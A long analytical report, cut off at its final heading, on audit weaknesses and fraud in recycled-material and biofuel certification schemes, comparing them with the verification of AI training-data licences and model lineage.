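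Auditors need some training but not much practice. A GRS auditor must have a relevant degree and two years' experience, or a school-leaving certificate and four years' experience. The auditor must also take courses, join at least three audits under supervision and perform one while a qualified auditor watches. After that, one GRS audit a year is enough to stay qualified.

The auditor observes the mill only during the visit and otherwise relies on the mill's records, which omit any undeclared bales. Unless the audit extends to suppliers, the auditor also cannot compare the mill's purchase ledger with the seller's sales ledger.

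### Ten rulebooks compared

Heni, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) compared the rules of recycled-plastic certification schemes for the Umweltbundesamt in *Analyse und Bewertung von Zertifizierungssystemen für Recycling-Kunststoffe*. The agency wanted to know whether the Blue Angel, the German government's ecolabel, could rely on such schemes. The team found 34 schemes and studied ten closely, scoring them on 75 indicators, most of them yes-or-no questions. Each indicator had a weight from 1 to 4. Mandatory on-site audits and detailed mass balancing were weighted 4, and surprise visits 3.

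RecyClass, which belongs to the European plastics recyclers' association, has two levels and so appears twice.

| Scheme | Points out of 176 | Do the rules provide for surprise visits? | Does the scheme owner also issue the certificates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecyClass, level 2 | 162 | No | No |
| RecyClass, level 1 | 141 | No | No |
| Global Recycled Standard | 140 | No | No |
| Materials Matter Standard (pilot version) | 135 | No | No |
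| ISCC PLUS | 130 | Yes | No |
| LNE (France) | 123 | No | Yes |
| Ocean Bound Plastic | 121 | Yes | No |
| PSV (Italy) | 87 | No | No |
| SCS (United States) | 82 | Yes | No |
| QA-CER (Belgium) | 74 | No | Yes |
| flustix (Germany) | 65 | Yes | Yes |

The highest-scoring scheme doesn't provide for surprise visits, while the lowest-scoring one does. Heni and colleagues call such visits a central tool for preventing fraud, but a scheme without them loses only 3 points out of 176. Some other points have little to do with provenance. The GRS scores higher than ISCC PLUS mainly because it requires environmental management, and the team judged the two otherwise comparable. QA-CER, PSV and flustix scored low partly because they published little and did not cooperate, so the team marked many indicators negatively for lack of information.

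The differences in audit depth are more informative than the totals. The GRS, the Materials Matter Standard, ISCC PLUS, RecyClass, Ocean Bound Plastic and PSV all require a site visit except in special cases. SCS, flustix and QA-CER make the visit optional, allow fully remote audits, or don't specify. Most certificates last a year, but a flustix certificate can last five, with annual surveillance audits in between. DIN CERTCO, which issues the flustix certificates, is accredited as a certification body, but its accreditation doesn't cover recycled content.

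Seven of the ten schemes require companies to account for all material flows in their mass balance, including losses, stocks and production waste. Only ISCC PLUS, SCS and Ocean Bound Plastic clearly distinguish the accounting models and specify when a company may use each. The GRS is detailed but doesn't explain how to include chemically recycled material in the calculation.

The study examined documents as they stood in October 2024, so it could measure what the schemes require but not what auditors do. The team also searched news, legal databases and campaigners' reports for known failures in the ten schemes and found none, but warned that failures might not have become public.

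### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat also had strict audit rules on paper. Since 1996, plants with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from a certified environmental auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each four-person audit team needs specified degrees and a new licence every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who file false reports can lose their licence.

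*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as mills do under the GRS. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (some 480 dollars at the time). The paper estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, and concluded that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

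With the state regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to accept.
- **Payment.** A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
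- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, at the same spot in the plant and typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the staff would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

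The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors cheated by reporting dust readings from boiler chimneys as just below the legal limit. They reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and placed 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 84 per cent of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with about 56 per cent of the back-check readings, a gap of 29 percentage points made up of false passes.

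The new system cut that gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

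Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the sample. The estimated fall is about half as large if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped, because a few plants in the comparison group were very dirty.

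Because the researchers introduced the changes as one package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants still under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those too. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

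*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and other supplier conduct in other supply chains. It similarly found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The audits were not randomly assigned, and buyers may choose to pay where they already expect violations, so payment may explain only part of the difference. But the study covers many countries, whereas the Gujarat experiment covers two regions of one Indian state.

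The textile and plastics schemes use parts of the Gujarat design. Accreditation bodies watch auditors at work, but an auditor who knows they are being watched will probably be careful that day. ISCC comes closer with its integrity assessments, in which it checks certified companies itself, either after a complaint or by random selection weighted towards risk. Under both the GRS and ISCC PLUS, the company that pays for the audit still chooses the certification body.

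Even a full copy of the Gujarat system would leave a gap in recycled-material certification. In Gujarat, back-checkers could measure the smoke themselves with the same kind of instrument as the auditor. A second auditor at the spinning mill could only recount the bales and redo the sums, which would expose a colleague who had overlooked volume inflation but not an undeclared input.

### Suppliers that auditors rarely visit

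The share of a supply chain that auditors visit matters as much as their honesty. ISCC also certifies used cooking oil, which fuel companies turn into biodiesel, under a scheme that is separate from ISCC PLUS but shares its audit procedures. The collectors who gather the oil from restaurants need certificates, but a restaurant usually only has to sign a form.

*Used Cooking Oil*, a December 2024 briefing by the European campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that a restaurant needs an audit only if it supplies more than 5 tonnes of oil a month. The group estimates that producing this much takes over 50 tonnes of fries, the output of about 18 fast-food restaurants. An average fast-food restaurant would therefore produce less than 0.3 tonnes of oil a month, far below the threshold.

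The group then examined ISCC-certified collecting points in China, Malaysia and Indonesia, the three largest exporters of used cooking oil to Europe. Auditors had checked a sample of the suppliers, such as restaurants, for only 9 per cent of these collecting points. The collecting points themselves must be audited to hold certificates. The low figure doesn't show that ISCC broke its rules, because the rules exempt small suppliers. But an auditor who never contacts the restaurants has little chance of finding out if a collector mixes in fresh palm oil and attributes it to them.

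The version of the form that ISCC (2024) uses for aviation fuel records the restaurant's name, address and phone number, the collector who receives the oil, and whether the restaurant produces 10 tonnes or more a month. The signer confirms that the oil has been used to cook food for people.

ISCC has responded to the wider dispute over fraud in biofuels, though not directly to the 9 per cent figure. In a statement in Biofuels Digest's *ISCC clarifies EU investigations*, it said that an EU committee met in March 2025 after a member state asked the Commission to examine alleged fraud in Chinese biodiesel. According to ISCC, the committee focused on strengthening certification in general, took no decisions, and did not single out ISCC's scheme. S&P Global, citing an International Energy Agency study, reports that ISCC has suspended the certificates of more than 130 companies and tightened its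 audit procedures. ENGINE's *ISCC forms working group to assess high-risk feedstocks* (2025) reports that ISCC also set up a group in August 2025 to develop better chemical tests, starting with biodiesel made from used cooking oil.

AI developers have suppliers of this kind too. Suppose a company sells a licensed collection of photographs from 50,000 contributors, each of whom ticked a box to say that the pictures were their own. An auditor could confirm that every contributor ticked the box and that the developer paid for the collection. But to check whether the contributors took the photographs, the auditor would have to contact a random sample of them.

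### Who audits claims about AI

Fairly Trained is the nearest thing to the GRS for AI training data. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, launched the non-profit in January 2024 with nine certified companies, most of them in music. Its main certificate is for models whose developers used no copyrighted work without a licence. Every item in the training data must be covered by a contract with a rights holder, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain, or belong to the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used for each training run.

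The developer applies, pays a fee that depends on its revenue, and describes its data and licences in writing. Fairly Trained reviews this account and can ask questions. This process matches the application and document review in GRS certification, but leaves out the site visit, the stocktake and the yearly reconciliation. An undeclared folder of pirated books would make the certificate false, and the evidence comes mainly from the developer, which has a reason to omit the folder. The certificate still has some value, because a developer that signs a false account risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, and one that has never checked its licences will find the form hard to fill in.

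In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) propose more demanding audits of companies that build the most capable models. They define these audits as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to unpublished information. They point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get stricter outside scrutiny than AI. Their four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

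The proposal is about safety, but its levels would also suit claims about data provenance. The lowest level resembles a GRS audit, a time-limited visit that depends on what the company chooses to show. Verifying that no undeclared data went into a model would require something near the highest level, because the developer could add data whenever nobody was checking.

Some AI companies have begun giving access to outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope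 and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms improve on the old Gujarat system in one respect, since an evaluator can publish a finding the company dislikes. But they don't meet the experiment's first condition, because each company made its own agreement with the evaluators and no outside body assigned them. Fairly Trained doesn't meet it either, since developers decide whether to apply. It also charges applicants, which is the payment arrangement the experiment replaced.

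Back-checks would be easier to add. OpenAI now has four outside assessors, and it could ask two of them to examine the same question separately. A regulator could go further and re-examine a random fifth of each assessor's findings, as in Gujarat. For training data, the first team might trace 1,000 randomly chosen files to their licences, and a second team might later retrace 200 of them. If the first team had passed files without checking them, the two sets of results would disagree. Neither team would catch data that the developer hadn't declared.

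Random assignment may be the hardest condition to copy. The Gujarat experiment had dozens of audit firms available, 42 in its first year, and none needed to know much about the particular plant. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and a developer might reasonably object to handing its data mixture to one it had not chosen. A central pool for audit fees could come sooner, because it needs only an agreement about money. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and an outside body could set a fee high enough to cover the work. The audit price in Gujarat also suggests a test for existing certificates. A certifier whose fee would not cover tracing even a small sample of the data has probably not traced one.

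The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because a regulator read the audit reports and could cut off their electricity. An accurate audit of training data would have a similar effect only if a bad result had consequences for the developer, such as losing a contract, a licence or the right to sell the model.

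## Fraud cases in recycled-material certification

The best-documented fraud in recycling certificates comes from India, where a tribunal has published inspectors' findings. Companies that sell goods in plastic packaging there must pay for a matching amount of recycling, a policy known as extended producer responsibility. They do this by buying certificates from registered recyclers, one for each tonne. The certificates are a form of book and claim, since a shampoo maker can buy them without handling the plastic.

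Shakti Plastic Industries, a recycler in Maharashtra, India, generated certificates for 274,000 tonnes and passed 268,000 on to packaging companies. Around 1 September 2023, inspectors from the Central Pollution Control Board, the national regulator, arrived without warning. Their findings appear in *Shakti Plastic Industries vs Maharasthra Pollution Control Board* (2026), the National Green Tribunal's order in the company's appeal. The state regulator had registered the plant for 288,000 tonnes a year, but the inspectors found machinery for 17,760. They counted 40 workers, while the application form had listed 125. The company produced no purchase invoices, electricity bills or sales records for most of the tonnage. The invoices the inspectors checked on the government's portal were for collection and recycling services, not for sales of recycled plastic.

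A check against the official register would have found nothing wrong, because 274,000 tonnes is less than the registered 288,000. The machinery list and process diagram in Shakti's application also came to 17,760 tonnes, but the state regulator approved 288,000 anyway. The regulator could also have watched the certificates accumulate on the portal, and the national inspectors criticised it for not doing so.

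*Dirty Deals* (2024), a report by the British campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, describes how the recycler Enviro Recyclean issued recycling certificates for 350,000 tonnes before its plant was running. State officials in Karnataka had approved the factory's operation seven days after approving its construction, although it had no electricity or water. The application included fabricated photographs and videos. An inquiry followed, and the state suspended two employees.

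The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian advocacy group, puts the total for the four recyclers at 693,662 tonnes, which other reports give as 700,000 or "more than 600,000". Down To Earth's *700k fake certificates, major polluters missing* (2024) cites a think tank's finding that this was 38 times what the recyclers could have processed. That implies a real capacity of about 18,000 tonnes, barely more than Shakti's machinery alone could process, so the other three must have had almost none.

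The regulator found the fraud through random audits, according to the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Fake Pollution Trading Certificate* (2024), a written answer to parliament. The regulator imposed charges totaling 3.55 billion rupees (about 42 million dollars) on the four. Shakti's share was 1.37 billion, and the state also ordered its plant to close. The company denies wrongdoing. It told the tribunal that it had recycled plastic for 55 years and that the inspectors had left satisfied. In April 2026 the tribunal agreed to hear its late appeal against the charge. In June the tribunal asked accountants and engineers from two outside institutions whether the amount was justified, according to Geosquare's *Pune Institutions Key in ₹137-Crore Environmental Penalty Case*.

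Prices help explain why recyclers fake certificates. Down To Earth's *plastic regime needs transparency* (2026) gives the official rate for recycling flexible packaging as 1,500 rupees a tonne and the real cost as 4,000 to 6,000. At that rate, a recycler that does the work loses money on every tonne, while one that fakes the certificate keeps nearly all of the 1,500. Shakti's charge averages about 5,000 rupees per certificate it generated. If that is the usual penalty, faking certificates is profitable as long as the chance of being caught and made to pay is below 30 per cent.

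The national totals also look odd. Recyclers had generated certificates for 6.8 million tonnes by August 2024, by the ministry's count, and Down To Earth puts the figure at 17 million by June 2026. That is over 5 million tonnes a year since the scandal, but India's regulator estimates the country's plastic waste at 3.8 million tonnes a year. The estimate may well be far too low, since companies registered 23.9 million tonnes of new packaging in the scheme's first two and a half years. That much packaging would make the certificates possible, though they would still imply that India recycles more than half of its plastic packaging.

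In June 2026 the regulator told the states to act against more recyclers, many of which seem to have issued certificates beyond their registered capacity. The rule that every sale of recycled plastic needs a tax invoice was supposed to prevent this. But much of that plastic goes to small informal businesses, and declared sales are taxed at 18 per cent, so even plastic that was really recycled is often sold without an invoice.

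### A fuel producer that may not have existed

The next case involves ISCC EU, which certifies biofuels. The European Commission recognises it as proof that a fuel meets the EU's renewable-energy rules. The same organisation runs ISCC PLUS with similar audits, so a failure in one scheme suggests the other may be vulnerable. The main difference is that governments also keep their own records of biofuel certificates.

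A producer in the United Arab Emirates claimed to make hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute, from waste such as used cooking oil. It issued "proofs of sustainability", which accompany each consignment much as a transaction certificate does. German fuel suppliers register these proofs in Nabisy, a state database. According to S&P Global's *German biofuels regulator links two companies to certification fraud* (2025), the German regulator announced on 6 May 2025 that it had permanently blocked the producer from Nabisy and strongly suspected that the company did not exist.

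The regulator did not name the producer, but S&P Global matched the regulator's description to EcoSolution Limited, the only maker of this fuel whose certificate ISCC had withdrawn that year. Certi W, a Latvian certification body, had certified EcoSolution in September 2024 as able to process several kinds of waste. ISCC suspended the producer for 48 months on 8 January 2025 because it did not cooperate with ISCC's own follow-up checks, known as the integrity programme. The German investigators then noticed that the company's Emirati credentials did not match a Hong Kong address in its audit papers.

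All the producer's documents had gone first to one supplier in the Netherlands, and the regulator had considerable doubts about whether that company existed either. S&P Global found a trader based in the Netherlands linked to the same Hong Kong address, also through a Certi W audit. If the link is right, it shows a weakness in the rule that buyer and seller must both sign for each transfer, because two signatures give no protection when the same people control both companies.

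Certi W's chief executive said that its audits always followed ISCC's procedures and that it was "not aware of the issue". This does not explain how an auditor came to certify the plant. The auditor may never have gone there, or may have visited someone else's plant. ISCC had terminated or withdrawn seven certificates from Certi W's clients and left 25 in force. Those seven do not necessarily reflect badly on its audits, because companies also lose certificates for routine reasons such as leaving the trade.

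The regulator then unblocked the suspended certificates that buyers already held, saying that it wanted to protect users' confidence. Traders had expected the fuel to drop out of the market and its price to rise, and some called the decision a poor precedent. The decision is defensible because a fuel company that bought a valid certificate in good faith could hardly have discovered that a factory in the Emirates was missing, and nobody will pay extra for certificates that can become worthless overnight. But it gives buyers less reason to look hard at their suppliers, and Germany goes on counting fuel of unknown origin as waste-based.

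A false licence for AI training data would raise a similar problem, although this comparison is an inference. Suppose forty developers had trained on an archive whose certificate later proved to be forged. None of them could remove the archive from a finished model. A regulator could still order the models off the market, which it cannot do with diesel that drivers have already burnt, but the developers would make the same plea of good faith.

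### The dispute over Chinese biodiesel

The case of the missing producer emerged during a wider dispute about waste oils. EU rules let fuel made from certain wastes count double towards greenhouse-gas savings. Used cooking oil can therefore be worth more to a fuel company than fresh oil, so traders can profit by passing off fresh palm oil as used.

Kotrba (2023), in *7 ISCC certificates withdrawn or suspended so far in biodiesel-mislabeling investigation*, reports that suspicion of mislabeling began when people in the market told ISCC of an increase of up to half a million tons in biodiesel from China, which had caused a steep fall in European prices. ISCC announced the problem in April 2023 and made unannounced audits of randomly chosen Chinese plants and of companies that authorities and others had reported. By late July it had withdrawn or suspended seven certificates. The German regulator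 filed charges against some companies with prosecutors in Bonn.

ISCC said that the seven cases did not conclusively indicate criminal behaviour. Trade figures are difficult to use as evidence because a surge in imports can make fraud likely without identifying any false shipment. Chinese collectors might also have gathered more used oil because Europe paid well for it. To determine whether a particular cargo is fraudulent, an inspector has to trace the oil back to the restaurants, which auditors rarely visit, or find a chemical difference between used and fresh oil that survives processing.

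The dispute then extended to ISCC itself. Denys reports in *European Commission “not yet taken decision” on suspension of ISCC EU certification* that ISCC disclosed in March 2025 that an EU committee had discussed suspending recognition of its certificates for waste-based biofuels for two and a half years. ISCC called the idea unfounded and without legal basis, and objected that it was being singled out although no rival scheme had better protection against fraud. By April, after meeting with the Commission, ISCC described a general discussion in which it was not the main subject. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the meeting persuaded ISCC that the threat had passed. In early May, S&P Global reported that the Commission had still made no decision.

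ISCC had an argument about incentives in its favour. It investigates members and publishes the certificates it withdraws, so a scheme that investigated less would have had a cleaner record. Suspending the scheme that reports the most problems would also encourage other schemes to report less. But ISCC earns its income from certification, and the first warning in 2023 came from the market, not from its annual audits.

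Both sides hoped the Union Database would help. It is an EU register in which companies record each consignment of renewable fuel as it passes between them. ISCC said in a statement carried by Biofuels Digest in April 2025 that it had enrolled over 90 per cent of its users in the database. Certi W's chief executive also called for the database to become fully operational so that auditors could compare one company's entries with another's.

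A shared register would make some frauds much harder. A trader could no longer sell the same certificate twice, and a factory that recorded sales but no deliveries of waste oil would stand out at once. Anyone who invented a factory would have to invent its suppliers too. But if a collector tops up a tank with fresh palm oil and enters all of it as used, the register won't reveal the fraud, because every later entry will agree with the first. Registers can also be hacked. In July 2024, someone broke into India's recycling portal and stole certificates for 10,244 tonnes.

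### British recovery notes

Britain has a certificate market much like India's. Accredited recyclers and exporters issue a packaging recovery note for each tonne of packaging waste they recycle or send abroad for recycling, and companies that use packaging buy the notes to meet their targets. Notes for plastic brought in £306 million in 2023. Phil Conran, a consultant who used to chair the government's advisory committee on packaging, and others in the industry gave the Environmental Investigation Agency an informed guess that 10 to 15 per cent of this was probably fraudulent, or £30 million to £50 million a year.

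The campaign group counted thirteen ways to cheat. Several inflate the volume of waste recorded. One source described companies that paid lorry drivers to leave the weighbridge, drive round the corner and come back, so that one load was counted twice. Other methods involve undeclared inputs. Some exporters fill the front half of a container with bottles that qualify for notes and the back half with plastic that does not. Others import cheap waste from Germany or Spain, blend it with British waste and claim notes on the whole mixture.

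Old wheelie bins are another such input. They are plastic but not packaging, so shredded bins do not qualify for notes. An investigator for the group, posing as a buyer, asked a dealer about claiming notes on 300 to 500 tonnes of them. The dealer suggested moving the material through a site in Coventry, which could supply photographs of crates, and classing it as crate. He later denied that he would ever do such a thing. Other companies refused the same request. One director said the Environment Agency, the regulator for England, would spot the bins in the paperwork because it had begun to examine the trade closely.

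The group also compared the notes with customs data. In 2023 exporters claimed notes on 611,168 tonnes of plastic, but customs recorded exports of only 567,593 tonnes of plastic waste. The gap of 43,575 tonnes, about 7 per cent of the claims, was worth £12 million in notes. Exporters may have declared some of this waste under another customs code. But customs counts all plastic waste and the notes cover only packaging, so if the claims were honest, the customs figure should normally be larger.

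Comparing weighbridge records with customs records can reveal lorries that were weighed twice, because customs never saw a second load, but it cannot reveal containers half filled with worthless material, because customs officers weigh that material too. In practice, detecting those containers depends on someone opening the doors, and most port inspections rely on a visual check.

Punishment has been slow. In April 2024 Roydon Resource Recovery pleaded guilty to illegally exporting waste to Poland in 2018 and had to pay more than £870,000. The sum took account of notes it had wrongly claimed over three years on plastic that the Polish site turned into incinerator fuel. The company was still operating when the campaign group published its report six months later. Some people in the industry suspect the government is reluctant to pursue large exporters because Britain could not meet its recycling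 targets without them.

### Organic cotton

Buyers of organic cotton have the same difficulty as buyers of recycled polyester. Trellis' *A lot of certified sustainable products aren't, and that's about to change*, an opinion article, recounts that in autumn 2020 about 20,000 tons of cotton sold as certified under the Global Organic Textile Standard turned out to be conventional cotton with fake labels. The article blames mass balance and calls for companies to trace every transaction. Mass balance does not explain this case well, because a forged label breaks the rules of every custody model, including segregation. The advice to trace transactions is sounder, because a forger would then need matching records for a farm, a harvest and a chain of buyers. Fraud can still succeed if a real farm overstates its harvest.

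### How the frauds came to light

| Case | Kind of false claim | What raised the alarm | How far the evidence went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian certificates | Volume inflation | Surprise audits by the national regulator | Certificates for about 15 times the installed capacity at one plant |
| Emirati fuel producer | Volume inflation, if the plant did not exist | The scheme owner's own follow-up checks | Strong suspicion, based on conflicting addresses |
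| Chinese biodiesel | Undeclared input (alleged) | Import volumes and falling prices | Seven certificates withdrawn or suspended, with no conclusive sign of crime |
| British recovery notes | Both | Insiders, customs data and an undercover buyer | One large fine, otherwise estimates |

Nobody credits a scheduled audit with finding any of these frauds. Certi W had certified the producer in the Emirates, and state officials had approved the Indian plants. These cases are weaker evidence against routine audits than they seem, because when an auditor refuses a certificate to a mill without proper records, no false certificate is issued and no journalist writes about it. Still, the people who found these frauds either arrived unannounced or had records that the suspect had not written.

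The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of fraud. Inspectors in India could count the machines and calculate how much each would have had to process. In the biodiesel dispute, where the suspected fraud was an undeclared input, two years of alarm had produced much suspicion but little evidence that would convict anyone. The British customs figures showed a gap but did not identify the companies responsible.

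The number of known fraud cases therefore depends as much on the checks as on the amount of cheating. Suppose that a trade contains 100 cases of volume inflation, of which regulators catch half, and 400 cases of undeclared input, of which they catch one in twenty. The public record would show 50 cases of inflation and 20 of undeclared input. A reader would conclude that inflation was the main problem, although undeclared input accounted for four out of five frauds. Detected frauds are also likely to be the clumsy ones. A recycler that claims 15 times its capacity is easy to catch once somebody visits, whereas one that adds 5 per cent of virgin plastic could go undetected for years.

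For the same reason, a scheme with no known scandals may be free of fraud or may not have looked for it. The German study of ten recycled-plastic schemes, including ISCC PLUS, found no reported failures in any of them. But hundreds of thousands of tonnes of fuel came under suspicion in ISCC PLUS's sister scheme, where traders were competing for a government subsidy and regulators had a database to search. Fewer people have been looking for fraud on behalf of recycled-plastic buyers.

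Random checks can correct for this, but only if the inspectors publish how many sites they visited. India's regulator found four bad recyclers by random audit, out of roughly 2,350 on its register. If it inspected eight plants, half were bad and the register might hold well over a thousand more, but if it inspected 200, the rate was 2 per cent and the register might hold fewer than fifty more. A member of parliament asked the ministry whether the number of fake certificates could be many times larger, and the ministry described the audits without answering the question. The regulator has not published its 2026 audit either, and since late June 2026 only a closed group of users has had access to the certificate portal.

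## Wrong and disputed claims about AI training data and model lineage

The licence on a public AI dataset is easier to check than a recycling plant's certificates, which an inspector can verify only by visiting the plant. Anyone can trace the dataset's text back to whoever first released it and see whether the licence on the dataset's page matches the original.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, showed no licence for 69 per cent of them. The share was 72 per cent on GitHub, where programmers share code, and 70 per cent on Papers with Code, an index of research. After searching papers and project pages, the team still found no licence for about 30 per cent. Most of the gaps therefore arose because uploaders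 had not copied the licence across.

Other labels were wrong. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but Mahari and colleagues could confirm this for only 176. They found no licence for another 164, and dataset creators had restricted the other 122 to non-commercial or academic use. The team attributes these errors to uploaders often mistaking the licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data.

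Experts picked the 44 popular collections in the sample, rather than drawing them at random. Five of those collections supplied more than 1,700 of the datasets, so one uploader's habits could affect hundreds of entries. The team also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid customers from using OpenAI's outputs to build competing models, but it is unsettled whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer made.

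A later audit by the same group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 datasets to the websites and AI models that supplied their material. Measured in tokens, only 21 per cent of the text was in datasets whose own licence ruled out commercial use, but 99.8 per cent was in datasets with at least one source whose terms did. For speech the figures were 26 and 78 per cent, and for video 33 and 99 per cent. The restricted text often came from OpenAI's models, and much of the speech and video came from YouTube, which forbids outsiders from crawling it.

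The 99.8 per cent figure is easy to misread because the team recorded source terms once per dataset, so a single restricted source appears to make every token in the dataset count as restricted. The team also left open whether courts would enforce such terms. It is safer to conclude that a dataset's label is a poor guide to its sources, since the two were inconsistent for 79 per cent of the text.

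### Terms lost between dataset and product

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to software. They collected records of 1.6 million models and found about 136,000 GitHub projects whose code loads one of the popular ones. The later licence conflicted with the earlier one in 17.5 per cent of dataset-to-model links and 35.5 per cent of model-to-application links. Usually a developer had put a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse, on something built from restricted material.

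Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the agreement too. But when developers change the licence on such a model, they most often choose Apache-2.0 or MIT, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Neither licence contains Gemma's restrictions.

The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how one reads the special licences that AI companies write for their models. Applications that drop those licences account for about 86 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications, and the remaining conflicts affect only about 5 per cent of all links between the two. A European Commission compatibility table that lacks rules for AI licences flags 3.2 per cent. A program that only downloads a model when it starts arguably doesn't distribute it, so a court might find no breach in many of these cases.

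Even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and the owner's copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked supply chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. The licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. Of the models trained on datasets that included both the licence text and the copyright notice, only 28 per cent kept the notice.

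These omissions probably did little harm by themselves, because an owner who chooses a permissive label is unlikely to object to reuse. But they mean a buyer who asks for documents will seldom get any. The same team could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models to an identifiable training dataset, even after counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors.

### Missing parents

Records of model lineage are also unreliable. Hugging Face has an optional field where uploaders can name the model that a new one was built from, but the site doesn't verify what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the site's models name no parent.

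In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 well-known model families by hand. They read the developers' technical reports, then the publications on each dataset and model named there, and so on. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model. In 14 of the 15 families, some dependencies led to a source that nobody had named.

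The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and methods behind its OLMo 3 model in unusual detail, and it avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But it fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3, which had taken some of them from another dataset, Big-Math, whose makers had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite them. Although the institute was honest and had checked its immediate suppliers, the material it wanted to avoid came in from further up the supply chain.

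Developers can also train on their own models' earlier output by accident. Hong and colleagues recount that Anthropic noticed an early version of Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented, and worked out that it had trained on Claude 3's text scraped from the web. A developer that scrapes the web may not know what it has added to its training data, whereas a mill normally knows when it adds virgin fibre to its recycled yarn.

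### An image generator sold as safe

Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023 and called it "commercially safe". Rivals such as Midjourney had scraped pictures from the internet, while Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. It also offered to indemnify business customers against copyright claims. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, including some from those rivals, and had never made this clear in its many presentations about Firefly's safety.

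The evidence came from statements in Adobe's own Discord chat group. The Decoder reported that AI-generated images made up about 5 per cent of the training data. People had uploaded them to Adobe Stock to sell, and Adobe trained on the library. iMore quoted a message in which an employee wrote that "we decided to include this content" in the commercial version.

Adobe did not deny that it had trained Firefly on Midjourney images. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that AI images were a very small subset of those submitted to Adobe Stock and that every submission went through moderation, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'*. Moderators can reject a picture that shows a famous cartoon character, but they can't tell from an acceptable picture what Midjourney was trained on.

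Adobe could still say that it had permission for every image, because the people who uploaded them had agreed to its terms. The comparison with recycling is an inference, but a mill is in a similar position if it buys bales with valid papers from a sorter who accepts material from anyone. The mill's customers still don't get what they think they are paying for.

### Did Huawei start from Alibaba's model?

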